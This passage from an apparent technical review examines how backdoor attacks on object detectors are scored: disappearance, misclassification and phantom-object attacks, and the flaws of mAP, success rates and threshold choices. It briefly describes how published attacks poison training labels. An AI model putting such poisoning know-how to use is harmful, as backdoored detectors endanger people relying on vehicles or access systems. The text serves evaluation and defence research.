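An extreme case makes the problem clear. Take ten photographs with one dog in each. For every photograph, the detector returns one box that fits the dog and 19 stray "dog" boxes on the background. All 190 stray boxes have higher confidence than the ten correct ones, which still clear the cut-off. The first correct box is at rank 191, where precision is 1/191, and the last is at rank 200:

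Precision at rank 200 = 10 / 200 = 0.05

The highest precision anywhere on the curve is 0.05, so the evaluator uses it at every recall level and AP is also 0.05. But the detector found all ten dogs, so the disappearance rate is 0%.

Now suppose another detector misses nine of the dogs and returns a single correct box for the tenth. Its precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.1 and zero beyond that, so AP is 0.10. A reader who took low AP as the sign of success would conclude that the attack on the first detector was the stronger one:

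| Detector's output | Dogs found | AP | Disappearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 stray boxes ranked above 10 correct ones | 10 of 10 | 0.05 | 0% |
| One correct box and nothing else | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 90% |

The score also depends on the AP formula. *DETOUR* defines AP as the plain area under the precision-recall curve. Without the step that replaces each precision with the highest later one, the average precision over the ten correct boxes in the first row is only 0.028.

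Even one stray box per dog can distort the result. If the stray boxes again rank above all the correct boxes, precision at the last correct box is 10 / 20 and AP is 0.5.

Badly placed boxes can lower mAP@50:95 much as disappearing objects do. If the detector returns exactly one box per dog, each with an IoU of 0.62, AP is 1 at thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and 0 at the other seven. The average is 0.30, although every dog is still detected at the usual threshold of 0.5.

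Luo and colleagues' own figures may show some of this. On triggered images, the backdoored Faster R-CNN kept 36% of the ordinary detector's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but only 26% at 0.75. The other two detectors also kept less at the stricter threshold. Worse-fitting boxes would explain the difference, but so would losing mainly the objects that the detector normally locates most accurately, so the evidence is only suggestive.

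### Re-testing UBA one object at a time

Dunnett and colleagues compared the two measures directly. They trained detectors with UBA and with BadDet+ on COCO, then measured mAP on triggered images and the class-specific disappearance rate:

| Detector | UBA, mAP | UBA, vanished | BadDet+, mAP | BadDet+, vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35% | 0.07 | 98.46% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65% | 0.26 | 96.95% |
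| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88% | 0.86 | 97.59% |

UBA reduced mAP to very low values on all three detectors, but it had a high disappearance rate only on DINO. On FCOS, the table shows an mAP of 4.89 under UBA, compared with 39.2 on clean images for an FCOS without a backdoor. The attacked FCOS still detected 71% of the triggered objects. Another attack on FCOS gave an mAP of 0.26, less than 5 points lower, but removed 97% of objects, compared with 29% for UBA.

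When the team inspected UBA's output, they often found duplicate boxes on triggered objects and "phantom" boxes near them. Both are false positives, which lower AP without making anything disappear. The team suggests that UBA's training labels are the likely cause. The attack keeps each triggered object's class and centre point and sets its width and height to zero, although Luo and colleagues describe it as removing the boxes. A detector trained on these labels could plausibly learn to keep reporting a bear, for example, but with a badly sized box.

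Dunnett and colleagues also trained a variant, UBA Box, in which they deleted the boxes entirely. On clean COCO images, Faster R-CNN scored 36.55 mAP with this variant and 20.41 with the original UBA, compared with 37.0 without a backdoor. The original UBA's zero-size labels therefore seem to have damaged Faster R-CNN's training.

However, deleting the boxes did not reliably make more objects disappear. On COCO, the disappearance rate rose by 6 points on FCOS, fell by 5 on Faster R-CNN and hardly changed on DINO. On traffic signs with fixed trigger positions, it rose from 27.99% to 94.40% on DINO but stayed near 4% on Faster R-CNN. Measuring the mAP of UBA Box on triggered images would be a more direct test of whether the zero-size labels cause the phantom boxes, but the comparison of mAP with disappearance covers only UBA and BadDet+.

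The re-test is stronger evidence for FCOS than for Faster R-CNN. FCOS kept a clean mAP of 37.59, so general damage can't explain its result. The Faster R-CNN with UBA had lost almost half its clean mAP, so general damage probably explains part of its low score on triggered images. Luo and colleagues reported a clean mAP of 36.9 for their own attacked Faster R-CNN. The two teams may also have used different poisoning rates, since *BadDet+* gives UBA's original rate as 25%, whereas Luo and colleagues state 5%.

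The two measures may also use different test images. In UBA's original evaluation, mAP was calculated with a trigger on every object, while Dunnett and colleagues measured disappearance with one triggered object at a time. UBA can poison several objects in one training image, so it might remove more objects when all of them carry triggers. This difference could explain some of the gap on FCOS.

### A steady mAP with most people missing

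When an attack targets a single class, mAP instead understates the effect, because it averages that class's drop in precision over all classes. In Chan and colleagues' attack on "person", Faster R-CNN lost less than a point of mAP on COCO, while 80.0% of the people disappeared from its detections.

The AP of the attacked class is a much better guide. The table compares its relative fall with the disappearance rate for the attacks on "person" and for one attack on "sheep":

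| Detector, dataset and class | mAP, clean to triggered | Relative fall in the class's AP | Disappearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, person | 76.7 to 74.5 | 65% | 67.3% |
| YOLOv3, VOC, person | 78.2 to 77.0 | 34% | 55.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO, person | 36.9 to 36.1 | 80% | 80.0% |
| YOLOv3, COCO, person | 53.9 to 53.5 | 57% | 57.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, sheep | 77.1 to 76.2 | 29% | 37.2% |

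In three of the five rows, the relative fall in AP is within 3 points of the disappearance rate. It is 8 points below that rate for sheep and 21 points below it for YOLOv3 on VOC.

YOLOv3's AP on triggered VOC images was 51.0 even though 55.3% of people vanished, probably because AP also counts boxes with scores below 0.5, which the disappearance rule ignores. AP can't normally exceed the share of objects that the detector finds, which would be at most 44.7% if the vanished people were all missed. Chan and colleagues report that the vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with over 0.75 for the same class without triggers. Many of the vanished people may therefore still have had a low-confidence box that contributed to AP.

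*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) gives a second example of mAP not reflecting an attack's strength. As the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 50%, the attack success rate climbed from 57.53% to 89.97%, and the AP of the attacked class on triggered images fell from 52.8 to 15.4. The mAP on those images stayed between 52.0 and 52.5. It was 3.0 points lower than on clean images at the lowest poisoning rate and only 2.6 points lower at the highest, even though the attack was stronger.

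### Where mAP on triggered images still helps

A high AP on triggered images can rule out a widespread disappearance. Precision is never above 1, so apart from small rounding effects AP can't exceed recall:

Share of objects that vanished = 1 − recall ≤ 1 − AP

If a class has an AP of 0.60 on triggered images, scored against the original labels, the detector still found at least 60% of that class's objects, so at most 40% vanished. This limit holds when AP and the share of vanished objects are computed from the same boxes at the same IoU threshold. It can fail when the confidence cut-offs differ, as with YOLOv3 on VOC. For an attack on all classes, mAP sets the same kind of limit on the share of vanished objects averaged across classes.

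A low AP is much less informative. For UBA on FCOS, an mAP of 4.89 implies only that, averaged over classes, at most about 95% of objects vanished. The measured rate was 28.65%, but almost any other rate would also fit within that limit.

mAP can also show whether an attack removed more than it was meant to. In *DETOUR*, the goal of a targeted disappearance attack is to hide every object of one class and leave the other predictions intact, but the success formula checks only the class that should vanish. A detector that returned no boxes at all whenever it saw the trigger would score 100%. Its mAP against the attacker's labels, which still include all the other objects, would be zero. In Chan and colleagues' attack on COCO, Faster R-CNN scored 36.5 against those labels, compared with 36.9 on clean images, so the detector still recognised the other classes about as well as before.

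## Scoring attacks that change an object's class

An attack that makes a detector report a stop sign as a speed limit sign has to add the label "speed limit" and remove the label "stop sign". The usual success rate measures only whether the new label appears, so an attack counts as successful even if the detector reports both signs in the same place. In one published test with a success rate above 99%, about three quarters of the objects had both labels.

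### The usual rule

The attack succeeds on a triggered object if the detector predicts a box of the attacker's target class that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object's true box.

Misclassification rate = triggered objects with a box of the target class / all triggered objects

Objects that already belong to the target class don't count, since the attack can't change them. Dunnett and colleagues use this rule. Chan and colleagues count the boxes whose class "changes" to the target class, with confidence and IoU both above 0.5, and divide by the number of objects of other classes. The word "changes" could mean that the old class must disappear, but their definition doesn't test for that separately. *CIS-BA* counts the video frames in which the detector misclassifies a person, which also doesn't settle whether the old class must disappear.

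The rule can also record a success when the backdoor has done nothing. If the target class is "person", an ordinary detector's correct box on a rider can overlap the motorbike's box enough for the motorbike to be counted as a successful attack. Chan and colleagues count only changes caused by the trigger, which excludes this case if the tester also runs the detector on the image without the trigger.

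### Two labels on one object

Suppose a detector returns two boxes on a triggered stop sign, one for "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.91 and one for "stop sign" with 0.83. The boxes overlap almost completely, but NMS normally compares boxes only within a class, so it keeps both. The attack counts as a success even though the detector still finds the stop sign.

Many detectors also score each class independently. In FCOS, YOLO and DINO, a box's scores for different classes don't have to add up to 1, so training can raise the score for "speed limit" without lowering the one for "stop sign". In Faster R-CNN, a box's scores do add up to 1, so the box can't score above 0.5 for two classes. But Faster R-CNN classifies many candidate boxes around each object, and one may score highest for "speed limit" and another for "stop sign".

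A detector without NMS can have the same problem. As *DETOUR* explains, DETR doesn't need NMS because its training matches each object to exactly one prediction. But DINO, a descendant of DETR, often predicted both labels when Dunnett and colleagues tested it.

### The true detection rate

To expose these duplicates, Dunnett and colleagues introduced the true detection rate (TDR):

TDR = triggered objects with a box of their original class / all triggered objects

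An attack that really replaces labels has a high success rate and a low TDR. The team re-ran the regional attack from *BadDet* on COCO and compared it with their own BadDet+, which adds a training penalty against the original class. The rates, in per cent, were:

| Detector | BadDet, ASR | BadDet, TDR | BadDet+, ASR | BadDet+, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45 | 75.94 | 99.28 | 2.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48 | 44.74 | 99.45 | 3.18 |
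| DINO | 99.26 | 58.34 | 97.27 | 1.54 |

BadDet has a slightly higher success rate on all three detectors. But with BadDet, FCOS still assigned the correct class to three quarters of the triggered objects.

A low TDR isn't always caused by the attack, because even a clean detector misses some objects. If it finds only 80% of the test objects without a trigger, a TDR of 80% means the attack has probably suppressed nothing. The right comparison is the same rate measured on the same objects without triggers. *BadDet+* doesn't state a confidence cut-off for either rate. Lowering the cut-off keeps more boxes of both classes, so ASR and TDR can only rise or stay the same.

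Dunnett and colleagues think the differences between detectors come partly from training. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions to each object, while DINO and YOLO match only one. Matching several spreads the training signal and lets some predictions keep the original class. The results on traffic signs with fixed trigger positions fit this explanation. BadDet's TDR was 5.77% on DINO and 3.14% on YOLOv5, but 34.46% on FCOS and 85.74% on Faster R-CNN. The COCO results fit it less well, since DINO kept more original labels there than Faster R-CNN did.

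### How many labels were replaced

An attack has replaced an object's label if the detector returns a box of the target class and no box of the original class. ASR and TDR don't give the share of such objects directly, because they don't reveal how often the two labels fall on the same object. They do set limits on it:

- The share is at least ASR − TDR, or zero if that is negative. Even if every object that kept its original label also gained the new one, only that many successes would be duplicates.
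- The share is at most the smaller of ASR and 1 − TDR, because a replaced object must have the new label and must have lost the old one.

For BadDet on FCOS, the calculation is:

Lower limit = 99.45 − 75.94 = 23.51%

Upper limit = smaller of 99.45 and (100 − 75.94) = 24.06%

The attack therefore replaced the label of about 24% of the objects, although its success rate was over 99%. The limits for all three detectors, in per cent, are:

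| Detector | Replaced by BadDet | Replaced by BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 23.5 to 24.1 | 96.5 to 97.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 54.7 to 55.3 | 96.3 to 96.8 |
| DINO | 40.9 to 41.7 | 95.7 to 97.3 |

These ranges are narrow because the success rates are close to 100%. With middling rates, the limits can be too wide to be useful. Suppose a test of 100 signs gives an ASR of 60% and a TDR of 50%. Both of these outcomes fit:

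| Outcome | New label only | Both labels | Original label only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few duplicates | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Many duplicates | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

The attack replaced 50 labels in one case and 10 in the other. Real results can be just as unclear. The Morph attack on YOLOv5, tested on traffic signs with fixed trigger positions, had an ASR of 66.37% and a TDR of 31.44%, so the replaced share could be anywhere from 34.9% to 66.4%.

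Sometimes even wide limits are enough to overturn a ranking. These are the results for Faster R-CNN on photographs of signs with real triggers, after training with fixed trigger positions, in per cent:

| Attack | ASR | TDR | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet | 94.06 | 99.01 | 0 to 1.0 |
| BadDet+ | 89.80 | 26.79 | 63.0 to 73.2 |
| Morph | 75.72 | 83.98 | 0 to 16.0 |

BadDet has the highest success rate of the three, but it replaced at most 1% of labels. The detector almost always predicted the false sign in addition to the real one.

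Testers don't need these limits if they count replaced objects directly. Their code already checks each object for boxes of the target class and the original class, so it only has to record the two results together. Papers should report all four shares: new label only, both labels, original label only and neither. It would also help to include only objects that the detector finds without the trigger. Otherwise, an object it misses without the trigger counts as replaced if the trigger makes the detector give it the new label.

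### A detector on which BadDet does better

BadDet+ doesn't improve on BadDet everywhere. On YOLOv5, Dunnett and colleagues found that the older attack had both a higher ASR and a lower TDR in every traffic-sign test. The rates, in per cent, were:

| Test images and trigger positions in training | BadDet, ASR | BadDet, TDR | BadDet+, ASR | BadDet+, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images, fixed | 96.57 | 3.14 | 91.97 | 7.54 |
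| Edited images, random | 93.25 | 7.64 | 87.04 | 14.00 |
| Physical signs, fixed | 82.08 | 21.77 | 67.66 | 30.90 |
| Physical signs, random | 81.20 | 17.88 | 67.43 | 34.63 |

The team attributes BadDet's advantage to YOLOv5's ordinary training loss, which already penalizes even a modest score for a wrong class. When the attacker relabels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, "stop sign" becomes a wrong class, and training lowers its score without any extra penalty. Adding the BadDet+ penalty duplicates this effect and may make the detector overfit. However, BadDet's mAP on clean images was 1.5 points lower than BadDet+'s with fixed positions and 2.3 points lower with random ones.

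Doing better on both rates doesn't prove that an attack replaced more labels. For edited images with fixed positions, the limits are 93.4% to 96.6% for BadDet and 84.4% to 92.0% for BadDet+, so BadDet clearly replaced more. For physical signs with fixed positions, the limits are 60.3% to 78.2% for BadDet and 36.8% to 67.7% for BadDet+. BadDet probably replaced more labels there too, but because the ranges overlap, only a direct count could confirm it.

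### Finding retained labels in older results

Chan and colleagues' original evaluation could already reveal retained labels, because mAP against the original labels should be low if an attack replaces most of them. Their global attack on Faster R-CNN with VOC2007 had a success rate of 61.5%, but mAP against the original labels was still 57.3, compared with 66.4 on clean images. If the attack had replaced 61.5% of the labels in every class, the detector would have found at most 38.5% of those objects under their original class, and their AP could hardly have been much higher than that. The detector probably gave many objects both labels.

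A variant of the experiment with "sheep" as the target class makes this easier to see. The attack gave 69.4% of the other objects the label "sheep", and AP for "sheep" against the original labels fell to 4.9 because of all the false sheep. But mAP was still 52.5. The average for the other 19 classes follows from these two figures:

(20 × 52.5 − 4.9) / 19 = 55.0

The same calculation gives 62.6 on clean images, so the other classes lost less than 8 points even though more than two thirds of their objects now counted as sheep.

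This evidence is indirect for two reasons. AP includes boxes with a confidence below 0.5, so some of the retained labels may fall below the success rate's cut-off. Also, mAP weights classes equally, whereas the success rate weights objects equally, so an attack that works mainly on a few common classes can have a high success rate and leave mAP almost unchanged.

The regional attack left fewer original labels in place. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's mAP of only 5.3 against the original labels is hard to reconcile with the TDR of 44.74% in the re-run. Training may explain the difference, because the re-run used smaller triggers and only one per poisoned image, so its detectors were trained on fewer examples of the attack at the same poisoning rate. The re-run may therefore overstate how many labels the original attack left in place. However, on traffic signs, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced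 duplicates when the team poisoned every eligible image, though still with only one triggered object in each.

Zeng and colleagues attacked two detectors on VOC before testing their defence, ODPure. The attack succeeded on 87.7% of attempts with YOLO and 94.6% with Faster R-CNN. On the triggered images, YOLO's mAP was 8.2, about a ninth of its clean score, while Faster R-CNN's was 44.9, more than half of its clean score. The attack therefore probably replaced fewer labels on Faster R-CNN, even though its success rate was higher there.

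The clearest case is in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*. On a dataset of mushrooms, its attack on the detector Grounding DINO had a success rate of 100%, but mAP was 82.3 on the triggered images, compared with 90.2 on clean ones. Every object outside the target class carried a trigger. If all of them had lost their original labels, their classes would have had an AP of zero, and mAP could not have exceeded 50 because the dataset has at least two classes. Some original labels must therefore have survived, though perhaps with low confidence. The same attack on another detector, GLIP, also had a success rate of 100%, but mAP fell from 90.2 to 35.1, which is compatible with every original label having been replaced.

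Duplicates can also make a defence look better than it is. ODPure makes many distorted and restored copies of an image and keeps the boxes that recur across them. It groups boxes within each class, so it can return both labels for one object. When Zeng and colleagues used a Poké Ball sticker as the trigger, the defence raised Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered VOC images from 43.7 to 78.1, close to the clean score of 80.5. Most of the original labels had returned, but the attack still succeeded on 46.0% of attempts, leaving those objects with a false "person" label. These false labels barely lowered mAP because they reduce the precision of only one of the 20 classes.

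### When a retained label matters

Whether a duplicate counts as a failed attack depends on how the system uses the detector's boxes. Suppose a gate opens whenever the detector reports a person. A marked car that gets a "person" box opens the gate even if the detector also reports a car, so the ordinary success rate measures this risk well. If the gate opens for a person only when the detector reports no car, the retained "car" label defeats the attack, and the share of replaced labels is the better measure.

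A system that acts on every box may respond to a false label even when the correct label is also present. A car that detects both a stop sign and a speed limit sign might still stop, as it should, but a car that brakes for every person will brake for a signpost labelled "person", whether or not it also recognises the signpost.

Other systems keep only the highest-scoring box for each object, so the attack works if the target class scores higher than the original class. Neither ASR nor TDR measures this. Chan and colleagues report that boxes with changed labels had an average confidence above 0.86 in the regional attack and above 0.8 in the global one. False labels with such high scores would often outscore the original label, but these averages don't show how often the original label was also retained and scored even higher.

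Running NMS across all classes has much the same effect as keeping the highest-scoring box, as long as the two boxes overlap enough. Suppose a detector gives 100 triggered objects both labels, and the target class has the higher score on 70 of them. The same candidate boxes then produce very different results:

| NMS | ASR | TDR | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each class | 100% | 100% | 0% |
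| Across all classes | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Switching to NMS across all classes lowers the success rate by 30 points, even though the attack now replaces 70 labels instead of none. A tester therefore has to use a particular system's NMS setting to find out what an attack would do to that system.

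## Scoring attacks that create objects that are not there

A tester can score a disappearance or misclassification attack by checking for boxes on a real object. A generation attack has no real object to check, so the tester must decide where the false box has to appear. Some papers require a box of the target class at a planned place, while others accept a box anywhere that doesn't overlap a true object. Ordinary detectors also produce such stray boxes by mistake, so the looser rule can give a high success rate even without a backdoor.

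### A box at a planned place

The generation attack of Chan and colleagues uses a target box 30 pixels wide and 60 high, centred on a trigger 9 pixels square. The attack succeeds if the detector returns a "person" box with confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the target box.

Generation rate = target-class boxes at the planned places / all triggers

The rates ranged from 95.4% to 98.3%. More than 95% of the generated boxes had a confidence above 0.98, so a stricter cut-off would have changed little. *ODPure* also defines the attack by location, as a false detection "in a specified region".

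The overlap condition tests the size of the false box as well as its position:

| Predicted "person" box | IoU with the planned box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 60, 9 pixels too far right | 0.54 | success |
| 30 × 60, 11 pixels too far right | 0.46 | failure |
| 45 × 90, centred on the trigger | 0.44 | failure |
| 9 × 9, covering only the trigger | 0.05 | failure |

A self-driving car would probably brake for the third box as readily as for the planned one, so this rule can understate the danger. *BadDet* reports success above 95%, so the rule could understate its results by less than 5 percentage points.

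The formula can also count one trigger twice, because its numerator is a number of boxes. Suppose the detector returns two "person" boxes of the planned size, one shifted 8 pixels to the left of the planned box and the other 8 pixels to the right. Each has an IoU of 0.58 with the planned box, but their IoU with each other is only 0.30, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps both.

AP against the attacker's labels is a poor substitute for the generation rate, because AP also counts real objects of the target class. When Chan and colleagues changed the target class from "person" to the rarer "sheep", the generation rate rose only from 98.1% to 98.7%, but the AP of the target class rose from 89.1 to 98.4.

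### A box around the trigger

Cheng and colleagues' attack, Align, puts triggers at the centre of real target-class objects in the training images and leaves the labels unchanged. These objects vary in size, so the detector has no single box size to learn, and the tester has no planned box to compare with the detector's output. The tester instead checks whether a target-class box appears "around" the trigger, but the paper gives no overlap threshold for this check.

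Two details make the test stricter. The tester puts triggers only where the same detector predicts no box, so an existing detection can't count as a success. The tester also goes through the triggers one by one, so several boxes around one trigger count once. Cheng and colleagues then ran the same test on clean detectors, with these results in per cent:

| Detector | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
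| YOLOv3 | 99.1 | 0 |
| YOLOv8 | 96.3 | 0 |
| DETR | 94.2 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.9 | 0.4 |

The last column is good evidence that the backdoor caused the false boxes. The choice of target class strengthens that evidence. "Hair dryer" is so rare in COCO that poisoning every hair dryer altered only 0.16% of the training images, so a clean detector is unlikely to report one by mistake. The paper's other target classes, "toaster" and "scissors", are also household objects that are less common than "person".

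### Any box that overlaps no true object

*DETOUR* scores generation without using the trigger's position. It has one formula for a chosen target class and one for any class. An image counts as a success if the detector returns at least one box that meets the condition:

Target class: class of box = target class, and highest IoU with any true box < τ

Any class: highest IoU with any true box < τ

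Generation rate = images with at least one such box / all triggered images

τ is the IoU threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give for these formulas. A false "person" detection in the bottom right corner counts even if the trigger is in the top left.

A box can count as a phantom even if it covers real objects. Suppose two people, each 50 pixels wide and equally tall, stand 10 pixels apart, and the detector draws an extra box around the pair. That box is 110 pixels wide and has an IoU of 50 / 110 = 0.45 with each person, so it counts as a phantom at a τ of 0.5. But a false "person" box that fits a parked car doesn't count, because its IoU with the car is above τ.

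Neither formula includes a confidence cut-off. This matters for DETR, the detector in these experiments, because it makes a fixed number of predictions for every image and marks the unused ones as "no object". If the team had kept all of them, nearly every image would have contained a stray box. Some published any-class rates are below 60%, so the team must have filtered the predictions. The paper doesn't specify whether the team removed low-confidence boxes or only those marked "no object".

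### Stray boxes without a backdoor

Suppose a clean detector produces an average of k stray boxes per image. If they arise independently from a large number n of candidates, each candidate has a chance of k/n of becoming one. The chance that an image has none is (1 − k/n)ⁿ, which approaches e⁻ᵏ as n grows. Therefore:

Share of images with at least one stray box = 1 − e⁻ᵏ

| Average stray boxes per image, k | "Success" with no backdoor |
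|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 95% |

In the target-class formula, k includes only stray boxes of that class, so the baseline is usually lower than in the formula that includes stray boxes of any class. A lower confidence cut-off keeps more stray boxes, which raises both baselines.

Real detectors make more mistakes in some scenes than in others, which lowers the share of images with a stray box for a given average k. If half the images average four stray boxes and the other half have none, k is still 2, but only 49% of images contain at least one. The formula therefore shows how large the problem can be, but the tester still has to measure the baseline.

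Real objects that the annotators missed also raise the baseline. If the detector correctly finds an unlabelled pedestrian, the box overlaps no labelled box and counts as a phantom. With an average of 0.5 stray boxes and 0.3 detections of unlabelled objects per image, the expected baseline rises from 39% to 1 − e⁻⁰·⁸ = 55%. A more accurate detector may find more of these objects and so appear easier to attack.

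Requiring the false object to appear at a planned location almost eliminates false successes from stray boxes. Any box with an IoU above 0.5 must have its centre inside the planned box, which covers 30 × 60 = 1,800 square pixels, or 0.6% of a 640 × 480 image. If stray boxes are equally likely to fall anywhere, two per image would produce a false success at no more than about 1.2% of triggers, compared with 86% of images under the looser rule. The main text of *BadDet* reports a clean-detector control for disappearance but not for generation, and this calculation suggests that the omission matters little.

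### Signs of a baseline in published rates

*DETOUR* gives no generation rate for its clean detector, but its comparisons with older attacks contain some clues. In these comparisons, BadNets uses a small patch learned in the top left corner, Blended lays a faint picture over the whole image, and SIG adds faint vertical stripes. The generation rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Trigger during the test | Target class | Any class |
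|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch in the training corner | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| BadNets | patch moved across the image, average | 27.40 | 58.25 |
| Blended | whole image | 69.60 | 75.12 |
| Blended | small patch in the corner | 36.72 | 56.77 |
| SIG | whole image | 70.48 | 81.57 |
| SIG | small patch in the corner | 70.60 | 74.88 |

Shrinking SIG's stripes to the small patch, which is 50 pixels square and covers 0.6% of the image, left the target-class rate at about 70%. The detector may report a false "person" in about 70% of images, whatever the trigger. Or a small patch of stripes may activate the backdoor as well as a full image of them does, but for one of the disappearance goals, the same change cut SIG's success from 66.14% to 33.50%.

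The any-class rates for the moved BadNets patch and the small Blended patch are also close, at 58.25% and 56.77%, although the attacks differ. A shared baseline of about 57% would explain this, and by the formula above, an average of only 0.84 stray boxes per image would produce it. The similar rates don't prove that the baseline is shared, because the BadNets average includes positions near the training corner, where the trigger works.

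If a baseline share p of images has a stray box anyway, and the backdoor independently adds a phantom to a share b, then:

Observed rate = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If the baseline p is 56.77%, Blended's whole-image rate of 75.12% would imply that the backdoor added a phantom to only 42% of images. The same correction would lower the rate for DETOUR's own attack only slightly, from 99.74% to 99.4%. The detector backdoored with DETOUR's attack may have a higher baseline, though, because its clean mAP@50 was 64.44, compared with 72.24 for the clean detector.

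### More boxes than before

*AnywhereDoor* runs the backdoored detector on each image with and without the trigger, removes boxes with a confidence below 0.3, and counts the attack as successful if the triggered image has more boxes left (Appendix B).

Generation rate = images with more boxes when triggered / all images

The rule has no condition on location, class or overlap. A planned location would make little sense because the trigger is a faint pattern tiled across the whole image. During training, the attacker copies every true box and randomly changes the copy's position and size. Some copies may overlap the real object heavily. These would not count under *DETOUR*'s rule, but they count under this one if they survive NMS.

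Comparing the detector's outputs with and without the trigger cancels stray boxes and unlabelled objects that appear in both. But the trigger also alters the image slightly, and even in a model without a backdoor this can raise a box's confidence from 0.29 to 0.31, which adds a detection if the threshold is 0.3. If such changes added boxes to 30% of images, removed boxes from 30% and left the count unchanged in the rest, the reported success rate would be 30%.

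The rates were 88.8% to 99.3% for Faster R-CNN and DETR, too high for random changes of this kind to explain. For YOLOv3 they were 50.7% on VOC and 49.0% on COCO, and random gains could explain a larger share of these. Running a clean YOLOv3 on the same pairs of images would show how much.

The rule can also miss a successful attack. If the trigger creates two phantom objects and makes two real ones vanish, the count stays the same, so the rule scores the image as a failure.

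### The same output under each rule

Suppose the tester puts a trigger on an empty road, with "person" as the target class. All boxes have high confidence, and nothing else in the output changes unless the table mentions it:

| Detector's output | *BadDet* | Align | *DETOUR*, target class | *DETOUR*, any class | *AnywhereDoor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New "person" box of the planned size on the trigger | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
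| New "person" box on the trigger, 1.5 times as wide and high | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New "dog" box on the trigger | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| New "person" box on background far from the trigger | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Stray "person" box that was there without the trigger | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| New "person" box on the trigger, but a real car vanishes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

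### Controls and phantom counts

A sound report applies the same rule to the backdoored detector and a clean one, each with and without triggers. For a planned-place rule, the tester keeps the planned boxes and removes only the triggers. The results might look like this:

| Detector | Triggered images | Same images without triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90% | 60% |
| Clean | 55% | 40% |

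In this example, the backdoored detector produces phantoms in more images than the clean one even without a trigger, so the poisoned training has made it less reliable in general. The clean detector also produces phantoms in more images when the trigger is present, which suggests that the trigger looks like an object. *DETOUR*'s trigger, a photograph of a mug, could easily cause this because COCO has a "cup" class. A clean detector could correctly report the pasted mug, and the any-class rule would count it as a phantom.

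The report should also include the number of phantom boxes per trigger, after subtracting those that appear anyway:

Phantoms per trigger = (phantoms with triggers − phantoms without triggers) / number of triggers

If 100 images with one trigger each contain 280 phantoms, and the same images without triggers contain 80, the attack adds an average of two phantoms per trigger. It could be adding two at every trigger or 20 at one trigger in ten, so an evaluation also needs the share of triggers that produce at least one.

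One false pedestrian is enough to make a car brake, but for a camera that counts people, every extra false box increases the error. *DETOUR* aims to turn the trigger into a series of objects, and its example images show many boxes around the trigger, but its success rate would be the same if each image had only one false box.

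## Choosing the overlap and confidence thresholds

Suppose a trigger lowers the confidence of a pedestrian's box from 0.9 to 0.4. The attack succeeds at a confidence threshold of 0.5, which removes the box, but fails at 0.3, which keeps it. A generation attack that adds a false "person" box with a confidence of 0.4 fails at 0.5 and succeeds at 0.3.

### Which way each threshold pushes

A stricter threshold leaves fewer boxes that count as detections. This raises the success rate of attacks that need a box to be missing and lowers the rate of attacks that need one to be present:

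| Measure | Higher confidence cut-off | Higher IoU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance rate | rises | rises |
| Misclassification rate | falls | falls |
| True detection rate (TDR) | falls | falls |
| Generation rate, planned place | falls | falls |
| Generation rate, any box that overlaps no true object | falls | rises |

Any of these rates can also stay the same, and the table assumes a fixed denominator. The pattern also holds with NMS, which discards a box only in favor of one with a higher score. Removing low-scoring boxes therefore never changes which high-scoring ones NMS keeps.

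The last row describes the rule in *DETOUR*, where a box is a phantom if its IoU with every true object is below the threshold. A loose box that has an IoU of 0.6 with a real car is an ordinary detection at a threshold of 0.5 but a phantom at 0.7.

Raising the confidence threshold can increase or decrease the share of replaced labels. If a detector gives a triggered stop sign a "speed limit" box with a confidence of 0.91 and a "stop sign" box with 0.83, a threshold of 0.5 keeps both boxes, so the label has not been replaced and the attack fails. At 0.85, only the "speed limit" box remains, so the attack succeeds. At 0.95, neither box remains, so the attack fails again.

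A paper can't choose values that make both disappearance and misclassification look more successful if it scores them at the same thresholds. It should justify any use of different thresholds for the two goals.

### One published rate is one point on a curve

For each triggered object, a tester can take the boxes that pass the class and overlap tests and note the highest confidence among them, or zero if there are none. The object vanishes exactly when this remaining confidence is below the cut-off, c:

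Disappearance rate at c = objects with remaining confidence below c / all triggered objects

As c varies, this is the cumulative distribution of the remaining confidence. A single published rate gives its height at one value of c. Suppose two attacks, each tested on ten people, leave these confidences:

- Attack A: 0, 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90
- Attack B: 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.62, 0.71

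| Cut-off | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 100% |

Attack B looks stronger than attack A at a confidence cut-off of 0.5. But lowering the cut-off to 0.3 recovers most of the objects B hid, while A's success rate does not fall. For misclassification and planned-place generation, the curve instead falls as the cut-off c rises, since it shows the share of attempts in which the false box scores at least c.

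A detector misses more objects as the cut-off rises, even without a trigger, so the effect of the trigger is the gap between the curves with and without it.

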